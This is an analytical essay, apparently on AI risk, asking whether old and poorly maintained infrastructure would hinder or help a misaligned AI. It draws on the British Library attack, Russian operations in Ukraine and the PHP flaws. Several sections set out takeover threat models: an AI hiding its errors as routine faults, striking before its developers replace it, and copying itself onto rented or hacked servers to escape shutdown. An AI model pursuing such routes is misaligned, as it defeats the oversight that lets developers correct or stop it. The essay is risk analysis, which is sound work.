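# Does the fragility of real-world infrastructure slow or speed a misaligned AI?

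## The question and the terms it needs

Hospitals, water companies, banks and government offices depend on computer systems accumulated over decades, many of which are old, poorly documented and weakly secured. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Some people who study the risks of advanced AI argue that the state of these systems would hamper such an AI, while others argue that it would let the AI in almost anywhere.

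The same server can support both views. Suppose a town council runs its payroll on a server that has had no software update for eight years, and the engineer who set it up retired without leaving notes. The flaws in its software have long been public, so breaking in takes little skill. Doing anything precise with it is harder, because a newcomer cannot tell which of three similarly named databases is live, or what else stops working if the server restarts. The council's own staff may not know either.

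The council's server is a legacy system, meaning old hardware or software that is still in use, often without updates from its maker. Another example is a shop till that runs a long-abandoned version of Windows. *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, gives three reasons why legacy systems are often more vulnerable to attack: their creators no longer support them, few people have the skills to maintain them, and they have known weaknesses. The shortage of skills could also hinder an intruder, since few people would know how to make such a system serve their own purposes, but the report counts it only as a weakness. UK government departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024 and put 63 of them in the highest risk category. They had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of the 228. The government did not know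 how vulnerable these systems were as a whole.

The British Library had many such systems when a criminal gang called Rhysida attacked it in October 2023. The British Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) explains that its systems were unusually varied because an Act of 1972 had merged several collections and organisations, and others joined later. The resulting network gave the intruders wider access than a modern design would have. The gang copied about 600 gigabytes of files and encrypted or destroyed many of the library's servers. The age of the systems then hindered recovery. The library had safe copies of its digital collections but no working infrastructure to restore them onto, and many of the old applications would not run on modern servers or with modern security controls. The National Audit Office found that the library was still rebuilding a year after the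 attack.

The case illustrates well how an old network helps an intruder. It shows less about how hard such a network is for an intruder to operate, because the people who struggled with it were the library's own staff. The gang wanted files it could sell or hold to ransom, and it didn't need to understand how the catalogue worked to get them.

The question is whether the poor state of infrastructure slows or speeds an AI's progress toward serious harm, assuming the AI has harmful aims and some ability to act through computers. How it might acquire those aims is a separate subject. The comparison is with the same infrastructure in good order, with current software, complete records and sound security. Progress can slow because each step takes longer or because more attempts fail.

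"Some ability to act through computers" will usually mean that the AI works as an agent, an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little or no human direction. An agent asked to arrange a trip would book the hotel and train, where a plain chatbot would only offer suggestions. The UK government's definition of critical national infrastructure gives a rough threshold for "serious harm". According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the term covers assets whose loss or compromise would significantly reduce essential services or significantly affect the economy, society or national security. In June 2024 an attack on a supplier of pathology services in London led two hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. That disruption is probably near the lower end of the harms this definition covers.

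### Three stages of an intrusion

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides an attack into four stages: surveying the target, getting within reach of a weakness, exploiting it, and doing what the attacker came to do. Three stages suit this question better: getting in, spreading, and producing an intended effect. Getting in covers everything up to the break-in, while spreading from machine to machine is a separate stage, because the condition of a network may affect each quite differently.

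Getting into a system usually requires a vulnerability, a flaw or misconfiguration that lets someone do what they are not authorised to do. A home router that still accepts the factory password has one. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *vulnerability* more broadly to include weak procedures, so a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who telephones would also have one. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, such as a fault in a phone's messaging app that the manufacturer has not yet discovered. According to the NCSC white paper, attackers generally begin with openly available tools that look for publicly known faults.

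An intruder with a stolen credential may not need a software flaw. A credential is a password, key or token that proves identity to a system, and like an office staff card, it works for whoever holds it. The British Library's investigators thought stolen credentials were the most likely way in, but the attackers had done too much damage for anyone to be certain. Getting in gives the intruder a foothold, a first point of access inside a network, which may be only one receptionist's mailbox.

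Spreading means using the foothold to reach more important machines. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, lists moving through a network and stealing account names and passwords as separate objectives, but each tends to make the other easier. Spreading can begin quickly. At the library, investigators dated the first sign of an outside presence to 23:29 on 25 October and the first sign of movement around the network to 23:32.

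A hardened system is configured and updated to leave an intruder few openings. A laptop with current software, and with the features its owner never uses switched off, is modestly hardened. Hardening is a matter of degree. The library had applied a recognised hardening standard to the server where investigators first detected the intruders, yet logging in to that server required only a password.

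The other obstacle is an active defender, a person or program that watches a network and responds to an intruder during the attack. The library had some active defence too. Its monitoring system blocked the suspicious activity at 00:21, within an hour of the first sign. The security manager, alerted at 01:15, extended the block and watched the logs. Colleagues then investigated further, found nothing obviously malicious, reset the password and unblocked the account later that day, two days before the main attack.

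What counts as an effect depends on the intruder. MITRE refers to manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, points out that a business process can look normal even after an intruder has altered it. These effects require very different amounts of knowledge. Stopping a hospital's booking system takes little knowledge of how the hospital uses it, whereas moving chosen patients down the waiting list unnoticed for months would require a good understanding of that use.

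Operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. NIST's glossary entry for the term also includes building management and door access systems. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how advanced AI affects the security of critical infrastructure, notes that an effective attack on such equipment still depends on knowing the physical process and the particular site.

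### Friction and fragility

Much of the public argument about how fast AI will change the world concerns adoption friction, the delay that arises as people and institutions grant permission, build trust, regulate and reorganise work. The best-known case that this friction will slow AI's effects is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that societies adopt new technology slowly, and most slowly where errors have serious consequences. They looked at some 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. The AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest adopters set the pace and the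 cautious ones matter little. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

The dispute bears only indirectly on a misaligned AI that breaks into systems, because an intruder does not ask for permission or wait for a regulator. Adoption friction can still matter before an attack, because it limits how many systems people have already connected to AI. It also affects defenders, whom *SoK* describes as held back by approval cycles and the need for human checks while AI speeds up the attacker's work.

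Operational friction is delay and error caused by the systems themselves, through missing documentation, odd configurations, or incompatible or unreliable equipment. It affects anyone who tries to use a system, with or without permission, so it could slow a misaligned AI. It is easy to confuse with adoption friction because the same example often involves both. Narayanan and Kapoor mention health-software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. If a hospital then declines to use the tool, the delay is adoption friction. The gap between the test data and the wards is closer to operational friction, and an AI acting without permission would run into it too.

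"Fragility" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that a system is easy to break into or that it breaks down easily, and neither implies the other. A heating controller that still has its factory password is easy to break into, but the building may stay warm without it if the caretaker can work the boiler by hand. A booking system with excellent security may still go down for a week after one routine update.

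Brittleness in the AI itself is a separate matter. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) considers the objection that autonomous hacking systems would stall or misjudge in conditions nobody had prepared them for. The paper replies that computers exchange network traffic in well-specified forms, which makes a network more manageable for a machine than the physical world. That seems fair about the traffic, but it is less convincing for the council's payroll server, whose peculiarities lie in how someone configured it and what other people rely on it for.

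### What human attackers can stand in for

Much of the available evidence concerns people who use AI to attack, whereas a misaligned AI would act without human direction. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that the vast majority of work on AI as a human attacker's tool would also be useful if a model began to attack with nobody directing it. That claim is about defensive research, but the same reasoning applies to evidence, because a stolen password works equally well for a criminal, the criminal's AI agent and an AI acting alone. Evidence from human-directed attacks about how easily AI tools find flaws or move through networks should therefore also apply to a misaligned AI, as long as the human was not doing the hard parts.

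Evidence about human attackers carries over less well to a misaligned AI where the attacker's situation matters, most plainly where their aims differ. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) models the attacker as technically sophisticated, motivated by money and limited mainly by human labour. Such an attacker picks whichever victims pay. *AI Integrity* (2026), which lists misaligned AI agents as attackers in their own right, suggests that one might instead tamper with its successor's training to pass on its aims. According to the paper, that target offers criminals minimal financial return. What criminals have chosen to do is therefore a poor guide to what a misaligned AI would choose.

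Secrecy may matter more. Failed attempts matter little to an attacker seeking money, because automation makes it cheap to try thousands of victims and a low success rate is still profitable. But if developers can still retrain a misaligned AI or shut it down, one conspicuous failure might be enough to end its plans. If so, the errors caused by operational friction would set it back far more than they would a ransomware gang. An AI that had already escaped its developers' control would face less of this pressure, though it might still have reason to avoid being hunted.

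An AI could be more or less patient than a criminal gang. A gang has to earn a living, so it moves on from a target that is hard to break into. An AI has no wages to pay and might keep attacking one network for months, or it might have to hurry because its developers were about to replace it.

An AI also depends more on computing power than human attackers do. They rent or steal what they need and can carry on if they lose it, whereas an AI cannot run without computers, which at first belong to someone else. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent singled out AI infrastructure providers as extremely vulnerable, partly because control of computing resources would help an AI increase its own capabilities. That is one person's judgement, but it describes a motive that few criminals share. An AI working inside a company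 may also start with access that an outsider would have to gain, which would make evidence about how attackers break in less relevant.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. For hacking, they include cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to test attackers or defenders. Benchmarks measure ability under known conditions, and researchers can repeat them with each new model, but a model that does well on them may not do as well on a real network. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, stresses the gap between a model's performance in evaluations and the usefulness of products built on it. The same caution applies to attacks, since in *SoK* the time AI saves an attacker depends partly on how realistic the environment is.

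In a penetration test, an organisation authorises someone to break into its live systems to find their weaknesses. The tester faces the clutter of a real network, but usually under rules that forbid damage, so the test gives much more evidence about how an attacker gets in and spreads than about the effects of an attack. Tests also don't find everything. The British Library commissioned penetration tests where it thought them appropriate, and the Rhysida ransomware group still got in.

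Real intrusions involve real defenders and consequences, but the records of them are often incomplete. Victims do not always publish, nobody counts the attempts that went unnoticed, and investigators often have to reconstruct events from machines that the attacker has wiped. When AI played a part, it can be hard to tell how much of the work a person did. The most relevant cases are those in which an AI system acted on outside systems without anyone asking it to, but an AI that oversteps during an assigned task still differs from one that means harm.

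Industrial incidents, including accidents and equipment failures, are evidence about the last stage. They show what happens to pumps, power lines and the people who depend on them when control systems fail, and how long operators take to restore service by hand. Few involve AI. They can help establish how much damage a given failure does, but judging whether an AI could have caused that failure requires other evidence.

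## The case that messy systems slow an AI down

The argument that messy systems slow an AI down rests largely on the difference between knowing how a kind of system works and knowing how one installation of it works. An AI may have read every manual for a payroll program and still not know that one council's finance officer corrects a pay grade by hand each March. Writers on the economics of AI, on cyber conflict between states and on the risks of advanced AI have each made a version of this argument, but some versions don't apply to an intruder.

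### Capability, power and consent

Narayanan and Kapoor make an economic version of this case. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they distinguish AI methods, the applications companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications. Each has its own timescale, and they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They also distinguish capability, which is what an AI can do, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. A model that could run a waterworks has no power over one until somebody connects it to the controls. In the companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, and should. For instance, the waterworks' managers can refuse to connect the model, or a regulator can demand a trial first.

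Kapoor and Narayanan accept that both of those checks depend on consent, which an intruder does not seek. In 2026 they replied to the writer Derek Thompson, who shares their view of jobs but worries much more about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, says that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They base their view of misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society can withstand and recover from attacks. *AI as Normal Technology* is therefore not evidence that an AI would break into systems slowly.

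Kapoor and Narayanan rely on a precedent rather than on friction. For years, automated tools have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders made them a core part of their own work. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions were not painless, recalling that 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines when the internet was young. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time, because many lack the capacity to defend themselves.

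They still rely on friction for biological attacks, where an attacker has to obtain materials, get access to special equipment and apply tacit know-how, the practical skill that people have never written down. They claim nothing similar for hacking, presumably because software costs almost nothing to copy. But an attack on a waterworks also involves physical equipment, and an intruder who wants a particular effect on the supply has to understand the plant.

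An AI would also need people's consent to get things it cannot take through a computer. To rent a warehouse or hire technicians, it would have to satisfy landlords, banks and perhaps inspectors, which would take about as long as it does for any other new business. Old computers add little to this delay, which comes from people checking whom they are dealing with.

External limits on an AI's power hold only while the AI cannot get around them. The AI Futures Project disputes Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. One of the six theses it rejects is that people could keep the risk low by controlling an AI without also giving it acceptable aims.

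### What an intruder would have to learn

Operational friction is the part of the case that fully applies to an intruder. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used "friction" to mean the small troubles that add up and spoil a plan. His example was a traveller who expects to arrive by nightfall, then finds no fresh horses at the inn and bad roads ahead.

*Friction, or, Why AI Will Not Replace White-Collar Jobs*, a blog essay, applies the idea to offices. A typical company runs on programs and spreadsheets that different people have cobbled together over many years, and its employees keep them working. Firms keep the old systems because hiring people who can cope with the quirks often costs less than replacing the software. Much of these employees' work is handling exceptions, such as an invoice that the system rejects for no good reason.

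The essay concerns AI that an employer has deployed. An AI that broke in would be worse off in one respect, because it couldn't ask a colleague questions in person as a new employee can. If it controlled somebody's mailbox, it could email a few questions, but the colleague might phone to check.

The argument depends on three obstacles together. Staff carry much of the knowledge in their heads, so an AI that copies every file still lacks it. Sites also differ, since two hospitals that bought the same records system ten years ago will have altered it in different ways, and what the AI learns at one may be wrong at the other. Finally, the AI cannot rehearse, because there is no exact copy of the target to practice on, and a mistake on the real system may set off an alarm or stop a service that people are using.

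If any one of these conditions were absent, the obstacle would be much smaller. With complete records, the AI could learn how the system works by reading them. If sites were alike, it could apply what it learned at one to the others. With an accurate replica, it could fail repeatedly in private. If nobody noticed its mistakes, it could experiment on the real system.

Scholars of cyber conflict concluded that states find this kind of knowledge hard to acquire. Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) argues that turning a flaw into a working weapon is complex, even though the virus that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges seemed to show that attack had become easy. This complexity makes attack harder and defence more feasible than people generally assume, and the modest advantage that remains goes to actors who are already strong. Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber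 Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) also treats the need for skill and the complexity involved as factors that make attack harder.

An AI could overcome the need for skilled people more easily than the complexity of the target. It could supply skill by running many copies of itself, whereas the states that Lindsay and Slayton had in mind had to recruit and train people. More copies would not make the target any less complex. If an AI has never seen a plant, a thousand copies of it would start out knowing no more about the plant than one does, though they could certainly work through its files faster than a human team.

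### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, built a general theory from such difficulties. Maschmeyer was arguing against scholars who expected computer networks to give states attacks that were fast, large and anonymous all at once. He treats hacking as a form of subversion, which means secretly exploiting flaws in someone else's system to turn it against them. A spy who takes a factory job and damages the machines is also practicing subversion.

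Subversion takes few resources because the attacker uses the victim's own systems. This also makes the attacker depend on secrecy and on systems that other people designed. A victim who discovers the intrusion can delete the malicious software and close the vulnerability, so attacks usually fail once they are discovered.

Maschmeyer measures an operation by its speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of the work to the effect. Intensity combines how badly the operation harms each target with how many targets it reaches. Control is the attacker's command over both the target system and the resulting effects. Improving one tends to weaken the other two. Working faster leaves less time to study the system, which leads to mistakes. A wider attack gives more victims the chance to notice. Control takes long study and often means choosing fewer or less sensitive targets.

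Limited control is the problem most relevant to messy systems. Intruders can control only the parts of a system they understand, and even those parts may respond unexpectedly. A hacker whose method fails cannot fall back on force, as a spy can with a locked door.

To test the theory, Maschmeyer compared five disruptive operations against Ukraine, all of which investigators attribute to Russian-sponsored hackers. Sandworm, a group within Russian military intelligence, carried out four of them. The setting favoured the attackers because they shared much of their victims' language and culture, many Ukrainian plants relied on Russian technology, and Sandworm had seven years to improve. Maschmeyer reasoned that if the trade-offs appeared even in Ukraine, they should be worse elsewhere.

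| Operation | Time it took | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Partial disruption, which defenders reversed within 20 hours and before it affected the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Disruption that ended within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Partial disruption that ended within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Some 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine, and victims in 65 countries |
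| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Temporary disruption at about 200 targets |

The last two rows, NotPetya and BadRabbit, make the best comparison because Sandworm used largely the same code for both. NotPetya was a self-spreading program that destroyed data while posing as ransomware. It spread beyond its makers' control, hit Russia's own state oil company and contributed to American sanctions on the agency behind it. For BadRabbit, the group made the damage reversible and stopped the program from spreading automatically. The work took twice as long, and the effect was tiny by comparison. Even so, 65% of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia.

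Five operations by one country against another are a small sample, and the attackers never explained what they wanted. Some analysts think the attacks on the power grid were tests or signals, so a short outage may not have been a failure. Maschmeyer replies that nobody would spend years on a capability just to try it out, and that Sandworm did not use the same tools again. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the attackers wanted longer outages.

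NotPetya is hard to fit into this argument. Maschmeyer counts it as a disappointment for Russia because Ukraine kept to its course towards the European Union. But it also cut Ukraine's economic output for the year by about 0.5%, which would meet most definitions of serious harm. Sandworm managed this in six months, partly because a software supplier had not updated its update server since February 2013. The result would have satisfied an attacker who wanted disruption and did not care where it fell. A misaligned AI might care, because it needs working computers and a program that spreads to 65 countries could reach the ones it runs on.

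Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, criticized the theory on other grounds, objecting that such a pessimistic assessment leaves out several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that cyber operations have many uses but become less effective as the attacker's goals grow more important and more urgent. According to a review by Ewbank (2025), Maschmeyer's later book, *Subversion*, argues that cyber operations face even greater constraints than older kinds of covert action. If Maschmeyer is right, an AI that tried to seize something vital in the weeks before its developers replaced it would be in about the worst position the theory allows.

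Maschmeyer's theory is about intruders, so the consent objection does not apply to it. A better objection is that Maschmeyer states the trade-offs "holding all else equal", for an attacker of a given ability, so a more capable attacker could gain speed without giving up control. All five operations also took place before anyone had AI agents.

How much time an AI could save depends on what fills the months of preparation. An AI can read code and documents much faster than people can, but it must still wait for events it needs to observe. If a payroll system behaves differently at the end of the financial year and nobody has recorded how, an intruder who wants to watch that happen must wait for the date. Maschmeyer's figures do not separate reading time from waiting time, so we cannot tell from them how many of the 31 months before the second attack on the grid an AI would have saved.

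### Faults in the AI itself

Messy systems would trouble an AI more if its own judgement were unreliable. *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* (2022), an Effective Altruism Forum post by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, predicts that the first AGI's judgement will be unreliable. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI that can match people across most kinds of task. All complex software has bugs and all people have mental flaws, so titotal assumes by default that the first AGI will have flaws too.

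Testing would not necessarily remove an AI's flaws. In *The bullseye framework*, titotal expects developers to fix the flaws that hurt an AI at its own job and leave the rest, which would be as irrelevant to that job as the chess champion Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories were to his chess. An AI that designs factories might have serious misconceptions about how governments react to a crisis, and its developers would have little reason to look for them.

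In the discussion under *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, titotal argues that winning takes far more ability than escaping and attacking, so many AIs capable of trying would be too flawed to succeed. A critic pointed out that Go programs went from beating good players to beating the best within months. The reply was that a program can play Go against itself at machine speed, whereas self-driving cars took much longer than expected because they have to cope with freak events, and experience of those accumulates slowly. titotal expects most of the steps in a takeover to resemble driving, since there is no training set for a secret worldwide conspiracy.

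Hacking probably includes both kinds of task. An AI can practise against copies of common software as often as it likes, and a computer can check whether it got in, so the first stage of an intrusion looks rather like Go. Running someone else's undocumented plant for weeks without anyone noticing looks more like driving.

A commenter on *The bullseye framework* raised a different difficulty, which is that developers may well train AI in the skills a takeover would need, including planning, persuasion, cybersecurity and the control of physical systems. The point is strong for hacking, because some researchers now argue that developers should teach agents to hack for defence. An AI with that training would be working within its own field when it broke into a network.

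titotal's argument survives the consent objection, because it concerns the AI's competence and has nothing to do with permission. Time is harder on it. The errors that titotal collected in 2024 came largely from ChatGPT 3.5, and they are poor evidence about the models of 2026. Better models will presumably make fewer such errors, whereas they will not make a hospital's staff write down what they know.

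However, the argument does not require every AI to be faulty. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) imagines a thousand hostile AIs, each estimating how many years it must prepare before it can win. The true answer is ten years, and the estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. The AI with the most optimistic estimate attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years, long before it is ready. With ten AIs, the first attack typically comes at about 7.5 years. With three, there is a decent chance that it comes on time and an equal chance that it comes four or more years early.

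titotal offers these numbers as an illustration and warns against taking them as a forecast. They depend on the AIs making their errors independently, which seems doubtful. A thousand copies of one model would share most of their misjudgements and would behave more like a single AI than like a thousand.

An AI that knew its own weaknesses might also wait, and avoid any step it could not perform reliably. Several people made this point to titotal in 2022, and it is probably the most serious objection to the argument. The answer in both posts is that an AI cannot wait forever, because people may discover its plans or shut it down, or a stronger AI with different goals may arrive. How long an AI could wait would depend on how closely its developers watched it and how often they replaced their models.

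*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues nearly the opposite, that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make clumsy mistakes that leave people a chance to stop it. Visible disasters would come from much weaker systems, and might well not lead anyone to act against the stronger ones. titotal also expects the failures to come from weaker AIs, so much of the disagreement is about how people would respond. titotal is optimistic, citing Chernobyl, which held back nuclear power for decades despite what titotal calls a surprisingly low death toll.

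Either way, people would first have to recognise a failed attack, which is difficult in a badly kept network. Staff whose booking system crashes twice a month may well blame the next crash on the system's age. The British Library's staff, too, investigated the first warning and let it pass. An AI whose errors look like ordinary faults could keep experimenting on the live system, and would learn much of what nobody had written down about it.

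## The case that weak systems speed an AI up

A badly maintained network helps an AI in part because staff mistake the intruder's errors for ordinary faults. The larger claim is that poor maintenance lets the AI in to begin with, at almost any organisation it targets. Old systems have many unfixed flaws, and an AI can use one to break into a payroll server without knowing anything about payroll.

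Launching the annual report of Britain's NCSC on 3 November 2026, its head, Richard Horne, warned that AI can now find and exploit, on an enormous scale, weaknesses "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He said the danger came from these weaknesses, since AI had not invented new ways to attack. He blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap", meaning that organisations run systems past the end of their supported life and put off upgrades to save money. Horne had criminals and hostile states in mind, but an AI acting alone could exploit the same weaknesses.

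### One opening is enough

An attacker needs only one opening that the defender missed. Suppose outsiders can reach 200 of a hospital's devices and programs, and its staff keep each one secure on 99% of days. If the lapses are independent, the chance that all 200 are secure on a given day is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13%. On the other 87% of days, an attacker who checks all 200 will find a way in.

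If better upkeep brings each device's chance of being secure to 99.9%, the chance that all 200 are secure rises to 82%. But a hospital with incomplete records may not know about all 200, so some may not get updated.

Human attackers rarely check everything, because they have limited time and easier victims elsewhere. An AI could check all 200 and do the same at the next hospital, which makes the forgotten machine in the basement more dangerous than it used to be.

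### One flaw in many places

Organisations also share software, so they share its flaws. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, announced two flaws that could let an outsider control a web server without a password. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks counted 22.6 million potentially vulnerable installations.

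PHP's maintainers had known about the flaws since at least 2024. According to ABC News' *What to know about the AI-detected security hole* (2026), they worked on several competing fixes, each with drawbacks, but made little progress because nobody knew of a practical attack. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, later called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed its security team's decision-making and lack of resources. In 2026 researchers using AI found a practical attack. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the foundation told everyone running PHP to update immediately. Some government agencies in the Netherlands and Finland took websites offline as a precaution.

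Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the fix, and mass activity began shortly after the fix (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026).

Differences between sites make an intruder's later work harder, but they give little protection against a flaw like this. If two hospitals run the same faulty version of PHP on their internet-facing servers, an attack that works on one has a good chance of working on the other.

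The repair, by contrast, had to happen separately at each organisation. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day of the announcement working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had taken effect. Missing documentation hindered the owners first, although it is supposed to hinder intruders. Some operators who updated promptly were still vulnerable. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that the maintainers had fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete repair in October.

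### Skill, speed and numbers

The shortage of people who understand old systems gives those systems some protection. Few burglars would bother to learn how a 1980s alarm panel works, for example. But an AI could read the panel's manual in seconds, and it could read the code of an abandoned program much faster than a specialist could. The shortage would then hurt almost only the defenders, who might not be able to find a specialist.

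Security specialists Adkins, Evron and Schneier argue in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) that an AI agent can be useful to an attacker without being better than a person at hacking overall. It only needs to excel in one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. For example, an agent with mediocre hacking skills could still be useful if it tried ten thousand networks in an afternoon.

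Adkins and colleagues think defenders can no longer assume that they will have time to fix a flaw after it becomes public, or that attackers can't use a flaw whose details are secret. They cite a research team that quickly reproduced hundreds of known flaws from public information. They also suggest that attackers could search for new flaws during an operation, instead of months in advance as they once had to. An AI that did this would shorten the long preparations in Maschmeyer's Ukrainian cases by whatever time the hackers spent looking for flaws, but not by the time they spent learning how a substation behaves.

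*Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), an essay on Schneier's website, says that most current AI systems, not only the best, can carry out cyberattacks automatically, though all of them do better in skilled hands. Until recently, serious attacks on infrastructure came mostly from governments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled more than 200 incidents affecting the country's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75% had links to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. If other attackers held back because they lacked the skill, AI removes that limit. They may equally have held back because breaking a power grid makes little money, but the lack of profit might not deter a misaligned AI.

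Adkins and colleagues also describe how defenders might use the same tools, from helping researchers find flaws to checking and repairing software before its release. In the last phase they describe, which matters most for legacy systems, organisations would use AI to find and repair flaws in other companies' products without waiting for the maker. This would help greatly where the maker has gone out of business. But a repair can break whatever depends on the old behaviour, and nobody knows what that includes on the council's payroll server. The three specialists raise this compatibility problem, along with questions about legal liability, and call all their predictions about attack and defence speculation.

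### What the NCSC forecast

Horne's speech came with an NCSC prediction that someone is "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. In the headline of its announcement, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency rephrases this as AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure "within two years".

A single ransomware attack would make the forecast come true, even if people planned and directed all of it and no essential service stopped. The forecast is good evidence that a well-informed agency expects AI to make break-ins easier. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that chooses its own targets, or about how much damage such an AI could do.

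The agency's reasoning does support the part of the argument about old flaws. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports the agency's view that criminals and states are more likely to use AI to extend their existing methods than to find new vulnerabilities. Even state-linked attackers often get in because victims have not applied an existing fix. Horne also listed physical processes that depend on computers, including electricity switching, sluice gates and refrigeration. He cited recent attacks on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets as a sign of how easily attackers could exploit civilian infrastructure.

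Some of the warnings have been premature. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, said that AI would transform attack and defence within months. By November, Martin reports, software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws, including over a thousand in one month in Linux, a widely used operating system. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks that used them, so the number of flaws found does not measure the harm done. But five months is a short time, and attackers may need longer to turn new flaws into working tools.

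### From computer access to power

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) tries to explain how an AI would get from a hacked server to serious power, which the arguments above do not. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AIs are working together to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could succeed with no more ability than people have. He imagines AIs that can do whatever a person working remotely can do.

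Much of the case depends on how many copies of the AI could run. Karnofsky assumes that training such an AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The calculations used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. So the computers that trained the AI could run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. These are rough assumptions made in 2022 for an AI that arrives around 2036, and Karnofsky uses them to show the possible scale.

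He then considers two situations. In one, companies have already put huge numbers of AIs to work. The AIs' main problem is that people could shut down the sites that hold most of the servers, so the AIs need property and computers that are safe from shutdown, which Karnofsky calls a headquarters. Human allies might rent one for them. Or the AIs might exploit flaws in a company's servers to appear to be earning profits while pursuing their own plans.

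In the other situation, people have been cautious and run few AIs. One AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a few people, earns money and rents more computers. To an outsider this might look like an ordinary group of traders renting servers. Karnofsky concludes that the danger is any AI that can find enough security holes to get that far.

His evidence that such holes are common was thin. He offered a "general impression", a list of serious breaches, a collection of quotations about cybersecurity, and a cartoon he admitted was "not-exactly-rigorous". The PHP flaws and the NCSC's report are better evidence than anything he had in 2022.

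Karnofsky's route is hard to dismiss because it requires the AI to know little about any particular place. Rented servers are much alike, and an AI that never tries to run a council's payroll does not need to know the finance department's undocumented habits. Most operational friction therefore would not affect it.

However, old infrastructure may not give such an AI much of what it needs. Large AI models run on expensive specialised chips, and the council's neglected server has none. The server might still help indirectly, if it holds credentials or bank details that the AI could use to rent computers elsewhere. Cloud and AI companies own most of the chips, so whether the first few copies get made depends on those companies' security. They spend far more on it than a town council does, though one respondent in the 2026 survey of experts judged AI infrastructure providers extremely vulnerable.

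### An AI that removes its own obstacles

Another reply to the friction argument is that a sufficiently capable AI would remove the friction. David Krueger, founder of the nonprofit Evitable, argues this in a 2025 post, *The real AI deploys itself*. By "real AI" he means a system at least as good as the best human scientists, and very good at learning from experience and dealing with people. He accepts that friction will slow the AI of the foreseeable future, but argues that it won't slow real AI.

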